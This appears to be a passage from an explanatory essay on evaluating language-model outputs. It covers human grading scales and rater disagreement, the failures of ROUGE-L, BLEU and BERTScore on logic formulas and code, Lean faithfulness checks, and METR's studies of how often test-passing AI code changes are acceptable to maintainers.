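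Averaging two graders' ratings of one output has a similar problem. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), which presents an automatic grading method, gives the example of one judge who disagrees with a statement and another who strongly agrees. On a scale from 1 to 4, their ratings average to "agree", an opinion neither holds. The paper adds that averages are probably still useful in practice alongside the separate ratings.

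In the Self-Instruct evaluation, the order of the eight models by average grade does not depend on the size of the steps between grades. InstructGPT-001 has more As than the Self-Instruct model, more As and Bs together, and more outputs above a D, so it would have the higher average under any numbers that kept the grades in order. Every other pair in the table would also keep its order. The assumption of equal steps would affect only the size of the gaps between averages.

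Where the distributions cross, as in the example of the 100 Bs, a researcher can report the share above each cut-off, as Wang and colleagues did for acceptable outputs. The researcher can also use ordinal regression, which *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* favours. In its usual form, this method assumes that an underlying quality varies continuously, and estimates the boundaries between the letters from the data. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* used a version that can also account for some graders being stricter than others.

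### Different faults with the same letter

A single scale also requires graders to grade different kinds of fault with the same set of letters. Two of the published examples of a C are a mistranslated formula, which a person would need to know some logic to correct, and a hotel questionnaire, which they could fix by asking the model for nine more questions.

Untuned GPT-3 got 64 Cs and InstructGPT-001 got 61, so by this measure they made significant errors about equally often. But many of GPT-3's Cs were probably valid answers that ran on into irrelevant text. InstructGPT-001 seems less likely to have had this fault, because it had learned from human answers where to stop.

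Separate ratings can show when a model writes fluently but is often wrong. Doostmohammadi and colleagues asked for ratings of an output's naturalness, its relatedness to the request and its format, and its correctness. When they trained and tested one version of Meta's LLaMA 2 in English, it scored 99 out of 100 for naturalness, 73 for relatedness and 47 for correctness.

Graders who give several ratings may let one influence another. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes evidence that collecting each rating as a separate task makes the ratings more independent but costs more. It also reports that rating scales were the most popular method, used in 56% of 147 studies, despite objections that people find them unintuitive and agree poorly with one another when using them.

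Another design problem is that good outputs collect at the top of the scale. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, most scores for repetition were 7, the maximum, because most summaries did not repeat themselves. On the Self-Instruct test, InstructGPT-003 already had 192 As out of 252. Even a much better model could gain at most 60 more, and the letters would not show whether its As were better than the earlier model's. More levels might help distinguish the best outputs, but they would also give graders more boundaries to disagree about.

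### Acceptable answers and preferred answers

A pairwise preference can separate two answers that would both get an A. The judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what an A is, which helps with requests such as a poem in the style of Shakespeare. But the preferred answer may still be bad, as with votes on Arena.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* reports both grades and comparisons from eighteen researchers and students at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, who judged answers to 332 instructions. They marked an answer as acceptable only if it met the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. They then compared two answers for helpfulness, rating one "clearly" or "slightly" better or calling a tie. They didn't know which models had written the answers, and they could use Google and other tools to check them.

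The study's Tülu models were versions of Meta's LLaMA trained on a mixture of human-written data and answers from OpenAI's models. The smallest had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the largest had 65 billion. The researchers also trained a 65-billion-parameter model on the human-written data alone. Human raters found its answers acceptable more often than those of the smallest Tülu model. But when GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of InstructGPT-003, the smallest Tülu model did better, winning 48.6% of its comparisons, while the larger model won 43.4%.

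In this reversal, GPT-4 supplied the preferences and people judged acceptability. Because people never compared these two models directly, it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal is due to the type of question and how much to the judge. GPT-4 was probably responsible for some of it, since its preferences among the study's 13-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the test had 805 instructions and the 5.2-point gap is slightly outside the 95% margin of error even if the two results are treated as independent.

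A reversal can also happen with a single, consistent judge. Suppose a cautious model gives plain but acceptable answers to 80 of 100 instructions and fails on the other 20, while a second model gives excellent answers to 60 and fails on 40. The second model wins at least the 60 comparisons in which its answer is excellent, so the judge prefers it overall, though it fails twice as often. The cautious model resembles the researchers' description of the 65-billion-parameter model, whose answers were more likely to be acceptable "(if not high-quality)". The acceptability rate is more useful to someone who needs a dependable assistant, and the preference rate is more useful to someone who wants the best answers and can discard bad ones with no trouble.

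Pairs of raters in *How Far Can Camels Go?* independently graded 119 of the examples. Their agreement was 0.84 on acceptability and 0.72 on preference, where the researchers gave half a point if only one rater called a tie. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, so they are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' kappa of 0.75 or with each other. If raters accepted 80% of answers, for example, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they called a tie a fifth of the time and otherwise split evenly, chance agreement on preference would be 0.52. Correcting for chance under these assumptions, as kappa does, gives 0.50 for acceptability and 0.42 for preference, which is a smaller gap. The results in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* are also mixed, with ranking more reliable than rating for coherence but not for repetition.

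Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested more directly whether ratings and preferences agree. People rated answers from 1 to 7 and, independently of those ratings, chose between pairs of the same answers. For 500 pairs, the researchers checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the preferred one. The two methods gave different results for about 60% of the pairs. Most of these differences, 45% of all pairs, were cases where one method gave a tie and the other did not. The two methods favoured opposite answers in 14.2% of all pairs.

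Still, the winners differed in about a third of the pairs where both methods produced one. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between graders, who agreed on only 62.7% of preferences even when they used the same method. But the graders' explanations suggest that the form of the question also mattered. In one case, the people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them separately penalised the first for being dense and for not following the instruction.

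The evaluation method also affected whether one system looked better than another. Bansal and colleagues trained one system to select a model's best answers using ratings and another using preferences. When people evaluated the results by preference, the system trained on preferences improved the model's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the improvements were 4.3 points for the system trained on preferences and 5 for the one trained on ratings. That 0.7-point difference, on 553 instructions, is well within the error, so ratings did not clearly favour either system.

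Comparisons may also give more weight to style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested model judges that were told to consider only whether an answer followed the instruction. Assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed them more often in comparisons than in separate ratings. The experiment tested only models, but the paper describes the bias as consistent with earlier findings on human judges.

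### When the guidelines are ambiguous

Graders may also disagree because nobody has told them precisely what the levels mean. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) examined papers from three major language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2022. Of the 677 papers with human evaluation, only 202 had published the guidelines they gave to graders. Trained students then checked 227 sets of guidelines for defects such as unclear definitions, missing advice on unusual cases and wording that favours one answer, and found at least one defect in 77% of them. The most common defects were ambiguous definitions of the task and unclear rating levels.

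The four-level scale has some of this ambiguity because it distinguishes "minor" from "significant" errors without a rule for telling them apart. Another team using the scale would have only the four short definitions and a few examples to go by. A written rule could settle some cases. For example, an answer with one item could get a C whenever the instruction asked for several. The hotel questionnaire would then keep its C, and "Thank God, I made it" would drop from a B to a C.

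Recent projects try to find such gaps before the main grading starts. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting models to specialist fields, recommends revising the draft guidelines before a calibration round, so that experts don't spend expensive hours applying unclear rules. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), people first labelled about 50 trial items, asked questions and helped expose missing rules. Five people then labelled each item independently, and all five gave different labels on only about 1% of items. The authors conclude that the remaining disagreements concern real boundary cases, not unclear rules. The 1% figure is weak evidence for this, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

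*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) classed a text as clear if two people gave it the same label and ambiguous if they did not, then compared the labels of 13 models with those of a third person. In the studies where people agreed relatively well, the models matched the third person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. The paper infers that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the labelling rules. This is plausible, but people can also disagree because a text is difficult and some of them get it wrong. More precise guidelines would help with ambiguity, but difficult texts call for graders who know more.

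Some ambiguity may remain however good the guidelines are, because an output can reasonably deserve either of two grades. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting graders select every level they consider reasonable. A grader undecided between B and C could then select both, and the researchers would know the output was borderline. If the grader had to choose one letter, the researchers could not tell from the grade whether the grader had been certain.

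Guerdan and colleagues simulated the effect of having too few graders. With one rating per item, the yes-or-no decision differed from that of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. The exact figure depends on how they set up the simulation, which they designed so that much of the disagreement was legitimate. Going from one rating per item to three improved the choice among model judges more than any other change they tried. The published Self-Instruct results are based on one rating per output.

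## Why do automatic text metrics misjudge logic and open-ended answers?

An automatic metric costs almost nothing and, unlike a human grader, always gives the same text the same score. Wang and colleagues used one, ROUGE-L, to score models on the SuperNI benchmark, but not on their own 252 tasks. One of those tasks, translating a logical formula into English, is short enough to score by hand.

### How the metrics compute a score

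ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of an output and a reference answer, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on a mat", the LCS is "the cat on mat", or four words. If the output has m words and the reference has n, then

precision P = LCS / m

recall R = LCS / n

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

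The two sentences about the cat have six words each and share four, so F1 is 8/12, or 0.67. Rambling lowers an output's precision, and leaving things out lowers its recall.

BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, looks at runs of consecutive words. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference (p₁), then the share of its two-word runs (p₂), and so on up to four words:

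BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. BLEU also limits how often a repeated word can count, so a model can't raise its score by writing "the the the". According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), BLEU has been the standard metric in machine translation for over two decades. It still spots poor translations and large improvements well, but it agrees less with human judgement when the translations are good.

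Embedding metrics compare words by meaning rather than spelling. The best known is BERTScore, which uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers (an embedding). It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. "Everyone" and "all people" have no words in common, but their embeddings are close, so BERTScore gives credit where ROUGE-L and BLEU give none.

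### The soldier formula

The task was to translate this formula into natural language:

∃x ∀y (soldier(x) → general(x, y))

Here general(x, y) means that x is the general of y. The reference answer begins "There is someone (x) such that if he is a soldier" and ends "then he is general of everyone". GPT-3 tuned with Self-Instruct wrote "There exists a soldier such that for every general, he is a general", and the grader gave it a C.

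The arrow means "if … then", and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If x is a baker, "if x is a soldier, then x is the general of y" is true for every y. One baker therefore makes the whole formula true, whatever the soldiers and generals are doing. Because soldier(x) does not involve y, the formula can also take the form

∃x (¬soldier(x) ∨ ∀y general(x, y))

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". In English, at least one individual is either not a soldier or the general of all people. The formula is false only if everybody is a soldier and nobody is the general of everybody.

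The model's sentence doesn't mean the same thing as the formula. It requires a soldier to exist, so it is false in a village with no soldiers, where the formula is true. It also makes being a general a property of one person, while in the formula it is a relation between two. In a camp of three soldiers, one of whom is the general of just one other, the model's sentence is true on its most natural reading and the formula is false. Neither statement implies the other, so a C seems fair.

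To mean that some soldier commands everybody, the formula would need "and" (∧) in place of the arrow. Many readers would misread it that way, and a grader who did might think the model was nearly right.

For ROUGE-L, the reference has 17 words (counting "x") and the model's sentence has 13. They share "there such that he is a general", which is seven words, so F1 is 14/30. A correct translation in different words gets less, and a single change to the reference produces a wrong one with a very high score:

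| Translation | LCS | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's sentence | 7 | 0.47 | 0 | wrong |
| "At least one individual is either not a soldier or the general of all people" | 5 | 0.31 | 0 | correct |
| The reference with "nobody" in place of "someone" | 16 | 0.94 | 0.85 | the exact opposite |

The first two sentences have a BLEU score of zero because neither shares four consecutive words with the reference. This often happens with single sentences because BLEU was designed for longer texts, and some versions add a small amount to each count to avoid it. Such an adjustment would not help with the third sentence, which has nearly all the right words but contradicts the formula.

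More reference answers would help a little. If the "at least one individual" sentence were a second reference, a model that used that wording would get full marks. But many other wordings are also correct, and the "nobody" sentence would still score 0.94 against the original reference.

### Swapping "all" and "some"

Researchers have measured the same problem on large sets of formulas, mostly for translation in the other direction, from English into logic. In *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) damaged correct formulas in controlled ways and scored the results against the originals. One change swapped ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). The swap affected 99% of the formulas in the MALLS collection, yet the damaged versions averaged 0.94 on BLEU, 0.95 on ROUGE and 0.99 on BERTScore.

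The swap often produces a formula like the one about the soldier. "Every soldier is the general of everyone" is a very strong claim, but if "every" becomes "some" and the arrow stays, the formula is true as long as there is one person who isn't a soldier, such as a baker. Thatikonda and colleagues also replaced the names in the formulas with single letters, which leaves the logical structure intact. BLEU fell to 0.49, a far larger drop than swapping "all" and "some" caused.

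Thatikonda and colleagues nevertheless recommend BERTScore, alone or combined with other metrics. They had GPT-4o write several translations of each sentence, and of the six metrics they tested, BERTScore ranked these translations most like a model judge did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 0.99, because GPT-4o may rarely confuse "all" and "some". Most differences between its translations would then be in the choice of names and conditions, which embeddings can partly detect. But a metric that works for that reason will still miss the errors that only someone who reads logic would notice.

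A metric might still be useful if it gave worse errors lower scores. Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, tested this on FOLIO, a set of English sentences with formulas written by experts. They made some translations that left out a condition and others that damaged the formula's main structure, for example by changing the first "every" to "some". They class the structural errors as more serious, which is reasonable given what happens to the soldier formula. But both metrics they tested gave the structural errors higher scores. BLEU averaged 0.40 for structural errors and 0.32 for missing conditions, and BERTScore averaged 0.82 and 0.73. Leaving out a condition deletes several symbols, while changing "every" to "some" alters only one, so the more serious error leaves more of the text intact.

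Suo and Emami also scored 105 formulas that were logically equivalent to their references but written in slightly different notation. Their average BLEU score was 0.485, which rose to 1 when each formula and its reference used the same notation.

### What a theorem prover can check

A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof that one formula follows from another. To test whether two formulas are equivalent, it tries to derive each from the other. If it succeeds both times, the formulas are true in the same situations, however different they look. A prover can easily confirm that the two versions of the soldier formula are equivalent.

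No program can decide equivalence for every pair of first-order formulas, so a theorem prover sometimes runs out of time without an answer. A plain equivalence test also gives only a yes or a no, so a translation missing one detail scores the same as nonsense.

Suo and Emami use the prover to run many smaller checks and combine the results into a graded score. In one of their examples, "Every car has a black, round wheel", a correct translation must imply five statements, including that every car has a wheel and that every car has a black wheel. It must not imply anything stronger, such as that everything, car or not, has such a wheel. A translation that omits "black" implies three of the five statements and none of the stronger ones. The score is the F1 of these results, here 6/8 or 0.75, and the failed checks identify the missing word. In their test with damaged formulas, the severity of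 the error explained 80% of the variation in this score and at most 17% of the variation in any earlier metric.

The advantage was less clear on real translations. Suo and Emami collected 434 from two language models, and experts checked the errors. Among the 185 translations whose vocabulary matched the reference closely enough to compare, Suo and Emami's score ranked a correct translation above an incorrect one 84% of the time, compared with 71% for BLEU and 67% for BERTScore. But only 10 of the 185 were incorrect, so these percentages are very uncertain.

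Vocabulary was a problem because a prover doesn't interpret the names in a formula, so it treats soldier(x) and isSoldier(x) as unrelated. When the models could choose their own names, more than 70% of their translations used some that differed from the reference. Suo and Emami's program matches the names where it can and flags the remaining translations instead of relying on their scores. BERTScore does score these translations, but the scores are useless, averaging 0.81 for correct translations with unfamiliar names and 0.82 for translations with major errors.

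The reference formulas can also be wrong. Suo and Emami checked 150 expert-written formulas and found errors in 16, or about 11%. A prover that compares translations with a faulty reference would mark a correct translation as wrong and one containing the same error as correct.

The output in the Self-Instruct task is an English sentence, which a prover can't process. Someone would first have to translate it correctly into a formula, which takes the same knowledge as grading the sentence directly. They would also have to decide, without the prover's help, what "for every general, he is a general" means.

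### Does the formal statement mean what the English says?

The same gap matters in mathematics, where computers now check very long proofs. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can check every step. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the English sentence it came from, a property researchers call faithfulness. The grading instructions in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) treat faithfulness as separate from whether the statement is true or its proof succeeds, since a false statement can faithfully translate a false claim.

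*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, is compact.) One plausible Lean version requires the set to contain at least one point, and another leaves that requirement out. The second version is false, because the empty set is compact and a function has no maximum on it. The English sentence doesn't state the requirement, but a mathematician knows it is assumed, so the version that adds it is the faithful translation.

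A third version reverses the quantifiers. The original claim is that some point x has a value at least as high as every other point's. The reversed claim is that for every point y, some point x has a value at least as high, which is always true because x can be y. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, and a reader who saw only that the proof had passed might believe that Lean had verified an important theorem.

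In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often Lean accepts a translation that doesn't match the original statement. They had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Their own system, which used GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed a faithfulness check by two model judges. Three human reviewers read all 67 rejected translations and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so Lean accepted a wrong translation for at least 24% of the statements. Most of the system's improvement in producing valid code came from Lean's feedback, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that failed the faithfulness check.

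Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review, which Zhang and colleagues had tested against human labels, found real translation errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations, so for these models the grading had become less reliable than the translation.

Specialists do not always agree about faithfulness. One textbook statement in the study concerns a map that is injective (it sends different inputs to different outputs) and a homomorphism (it preserves the algebraic structure). The Lean version stated only that the map was injective, but it used a built-in definition that guarantees the map is a homomorphism. Two of the three reviewers rejected this version and one accepted it. Both views are reasonable, because the translation keeps all the mathematical content but leaves part of it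 implicit.

If a trusted Lean version of a statement exists, a program can try to prove that a new version is equivalent to it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations. Both translations in each pair had passed the faithfulness check, and people had confirmed one of them. The program proved 113 pairs equivalent and reached no conclusion about the other 70. It succeeded with all 46 pairs that differed only superficially, but with only about half of the rest. Failure to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a translation is wrong.

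Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that a successful proof of equivalence can mislead too. Any two true statements are logically equivalent because they have the same truth value. A prover can use Lean's library to prove both "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", so it can prove them equivalent without relating one to the other. The problem gets worse as provers improve, since they can prove more unrelated statements outright. When asked only for a valid proof, a language model proved about two in five non-equivalent pairs "equivalent" in this sense.

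Li and colleagues accept only proofs that turn one statement into the other through permitted steps, such as rearranging it or replacing a phrase with one that the library defines as equal. In their audit, this test rejected all 104 non-equivalent pairs but accepted only 81% of the 407 equivalent ones. Like every method that relies on a reference, it also approves translations that copy the reference's mistakes.

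Without a reference, graders can check a formal statement by translating it back into English. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), a translator who has seen only the Lean code turns it into English, and a model judge then decides whether the translation and the textbook's statement imply each other. This would catch the soldier error if the translator correctly stated what the model's sentence means. But a mistake in the back-translation can hide an error or make a correct formal statement look wrong, and the last step is still a judgement about two English sentences.

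People therefore still check the statement being proved, even when programs check everything else. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent programs checked the proof, and two more confirmed that it proved exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted that version, which is far shorter than the proof and so realistic for people to read and discuss.

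### Text overlap and computer programs

Text overlap misjudges programs for much the same reasons as it misjudges logic. Suppose the task is to add 1 to every number in a list called l, and the reference solution in the programming language Python is

`return [i + 1 for i in l]`

Changing the plus to a minus makes the program wrong for every number, but it still gets a BLEU of 0.66 if each name and symbol counts as a word. This version works perfectly and gets 0:

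`return list(map(lambda n: n + 1, l))`

For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues had Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, write many solutions to each HumanEval problem, then compared the BLEU scores of the correct and incorrect ones. The scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. *VerilogEval* (2023) reported a similar overlap for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

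*CodeBLEU* (2020) is a partial counterexample, reporting correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between BLEU and human scores on three programming tasks. However, each task compared only three or four systems, and a correlation has to exceed 0.95 with four systems, or 0.997 with three, to be statistically significant. BLEU can also rank systems correctly while misjudging single programs, because a much better system tends to write code that looks more like the reference on average. BLEU could therefore help someone choose between a very good system and a very bad one, but a particular program's score is little evidence of whether it works.

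*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) likewise says that a metric like BLEU may serve as a first rough measure for code but can't assess whether the code works. Chen and colleagues instead ran each program on a set of tests, and this became the usual method.

### Open-ended answers and short ones

Like the two answers about sleep, a good output and its reference may have little in common even in meaning. The examples that Wang and colleagues published with their grades make this easy to see. The ROUGE-L scores below come from applying the formula to each output and its reference answer:

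| Task | Human grade | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips for calming nerves before a class presentation | A | 0.16 |
| User story for Gmail | A | 0.49 |
| CSS code for a light red colour | B | 0 |
| Translation of the soldier formula | C | 0.47 |
| Alliteration about David's hat | D | 0.36 |

The tips for nervous students include practising in front of friends, avoiding too much caffeine and taking deep breaths. The reference answer is mostly about preparation and recovering from mistakes. Both answers are sensible, but they share little beyond words such as "in front of" and "you". The Gmail story scores higher mainly because user stories conventionally begin "As a user, I want to be able to". The colour codes score 0 because each is a single "word" and the two don't match. David's sentence scores 0.36 because it contains "David" and "a", which make up a large share of such a short answer.

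Five examples are too few to estimate how well ROUGE-L agrees with human grades in general. Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured this agreement on 20 English tasks from SuperNI using pairwise accuracy, which counts matching ties as well as matching rankings. On tasks with short answers, such as choosing which of two people a pronoun refers to, ROUGE-L scored 0.90. GPT-4, judging with the reference answers, scored only slightly higher, at 0.93. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a title for a text, ROUGE-L fell to 0.48, while BERTScore scored 0.54 and GPT-4 scored 0.58.

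On long answers, none of these methods was clearly much better than giving every output the same score. If human ratings tied as often on long answers as they did overall (56% of pairs), a constant score would have reached 0.56, more than ROUGE-L or BERTScore. This comparison is rough because the share of ties varied widely between tasks.

Text overlap works well when there is one right answer of a word or two, because a correct output will usually match it. ROUGE-L is also free, fast and easy to reproduce, and it penalises an added full stop or a few extra words less than exact match does. Many SuperNI tasks have short answers like this, so ROUGE-L was a sensible choice for that benchmark, and the 0.90 suggests that paying for human graders on such tasks would add little.

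Even on short answers, the scores can be too high. In one task, the model states how two sentences are related by answering "B entails A", "B contradicts A" or "B neutral A". Any wrong choice shares two of its three words with the right one, so it scores about 0.66. Right answers still score higher than wrong ones, so the ranking within the task is unaffected. But a model that got every item wrong would average about 66 out of 100 on this task, which would raise its average over the whole benchmark.

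ROUGE-L can also score short answers too low when their wording differs from the expected answer. When Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested models in Swedish, ROUGE-L's accuracy on short answers fell to 0.82. The models sometimes replied *sannolikt* ("probable") when the permitted answers included *troligt* ("likely"). A human grader could see that the model had understood the question and merely used the wrong label, but ROUGE-L gives it zero, the same score as an irrelevant answer.

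## When a program passes its tests, would the people who maintain the code accept it?

Programmers can run a program, unlike a set of tips or an English sentence, so they can check what it does instead of how closely its text matches a reference answer. The usual check is a unit test, a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the task is to add 1 to every number in a list, a test might supply 1, 2, 3 and expect 2, 3, 4. The correct solution that got a BLEU score of 0 passes this test. The solution with the minus sign, which got 0.66, returns 0, 1, 2 and fails.

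A test covers only its own input, though. With an empty list, the version with the minus sign would pass because there would be nothing to subtract from. With a list containing only the number 1, a program that doubled every number would pass too. Programmers therefore write several tests for different kinds of input, and benchmarks usually credit only programs that pass all of them.

METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. One task in its August 2025 study, *Research Update*, was to write a JavaScript function that returns part of a text by counting the characters a reader sees. A family emoji looks like one character but consists of several people joined by invisible codes. In one test, the text is a tulip, a family and a pointing hand, and the function must return the second character, which is the whole family. JavaScript's built-in function would return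 half of the code for the tulip. The person who wrote the function wrote 26 such tests, which cover ten kinds of input, including empty texts and positions counted from the end.

Those tests can't show whether the code is easy to read or well documented. Both qualities matter to the project's maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. A programmer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer reads it and either merges it into the main version or asks for revisions. This decision is a two-level rating by a specialist who knows the project and often requested the change.

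In the best-known benchmark of this kind of work, maintainers do not judge the code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the website GitHub. A model has to change the project's code so that it passes the tests that came with the human solution.

### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

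METR compared the two kinds of grading on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent that could run commands and edit files, attempted the same issues without seeing the tests. It passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of 19 percentage points.

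METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged whether a maintainer could merge them without substantial extra work. They found that none of the 15 was ready. Four of them had passed all the tests, but these had many of the same faults as the other eleven:

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
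| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The 25% in the first row represents a single change that passed every test even though part of its main function was missing or wrong. The tests were never meant to detect the other faults, which were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed.

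Four passing changes is a very small sample. If maintainers would merge half of all such changes, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. The result suggests that fewer than half of such changes are mergeable, but it can't show that almost none are. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and they didn't review any human-written changes in the same way, so it is hard to know how strict they were.

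A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how close the changes were to being acceptable. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a change that had passed the tests ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. On the four-level scale, many of these changes might have got a B from someone who needed a working function and a C from someone who had to maintain it for years. The two projects are large and mature, with high standards for documentation and testing, and the maintainers of a small private project might have accepted some of the same code.

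### What four maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison that dealt with several of these problems. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes on GitHub, where they normally review code, without being told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their reasons.

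Five models wrote the changes, which addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The oldest model was an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that had failed, and used the 31 failed changes to check this. Those 31 addressed 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one of those issues.

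The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged before the benchmark existed, and accepted only 68% of them.

This figure is the closest the study comes to measuring inter-rater agreement, because METR had only one maintainer review each change, even at scikit-learn, where it had two maintainers. In effect, the reviewing maintainer agreed with the project's earlier decision about two times in three. The disagreements were often narrow. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, and put about 85% of the human changes at least 80% of the way there. So at least half of the human changes they turned down were, by their own estimate, mostly finished. Many changes were close to the line between acceptance and a request for revisions, just as many cases were close to the line between B and C on the four-level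 scale.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

If maintainers turn down a third of good human work, some of their rejections of AI work must also be due to strictness or chance. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted acceptance = share of the model's changes accepted / 0.68

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes that had previously been merged, so a model whose changes they accept 34% of the time gets a corrected score of 34/68, or 50%. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human changes pass the tests.

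The five models' acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below their test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it (standard error 2.7). These differences imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers accepted about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it. Before the adjustment, maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the changes that had passed the tests.

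The division is reasonable but rough. The standard error of the result does not include the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from just 47 changes. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since their own projects had merged them. That would make the 68% too high and the adjusted figures for the models too low.

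The formula assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of the changes they ought to refuse, the share of good changes would be (23 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 22%, instead of 33%. Finding out how often this happened would take a second review of the accepted changes. But under any of these assumptions, a test score of 58% greatly overstates how often a maintainer would have accepted the change as it stood.

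### Why maintainers turned changes down

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection. Some changes did not properly solve the problem in the issue. Others solved it but broke something else in the project. The rest worked but were badly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. They accepted few more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from 3.7 Sonnet, though many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models by this measure.

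Claude 4 Opus's mistakes had become much easier to fix, but the acceptance rates barely show this advance, because a two-level scale can't record how hard a rejected program is to fix. Graders also need different knowledge to judge each of the three reasons. Any competent Python programmer could notice wordy code, but foreseeing that a change in one file will break another may take someone who knows the whole project.

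METR could not tell whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance was growing. Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The conditions of the review affect how far the 24 points apply elsewhere. The models had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. One round of comments would settle many of the complaints about style, and METR explicitly does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change, though METR told them that the changes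 had passed a set of tests.

The review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any. In the earlier study, all four changes that passed had too few tests of their own, which alone would have ruled them out. The earlier tasks were also much bigger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. These differences could easily explain why METR found no mergeable changes in 2025 and a fair number in 2026, so the two results need not conflict.

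The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the acceptance rates describe models that are more than a year old.

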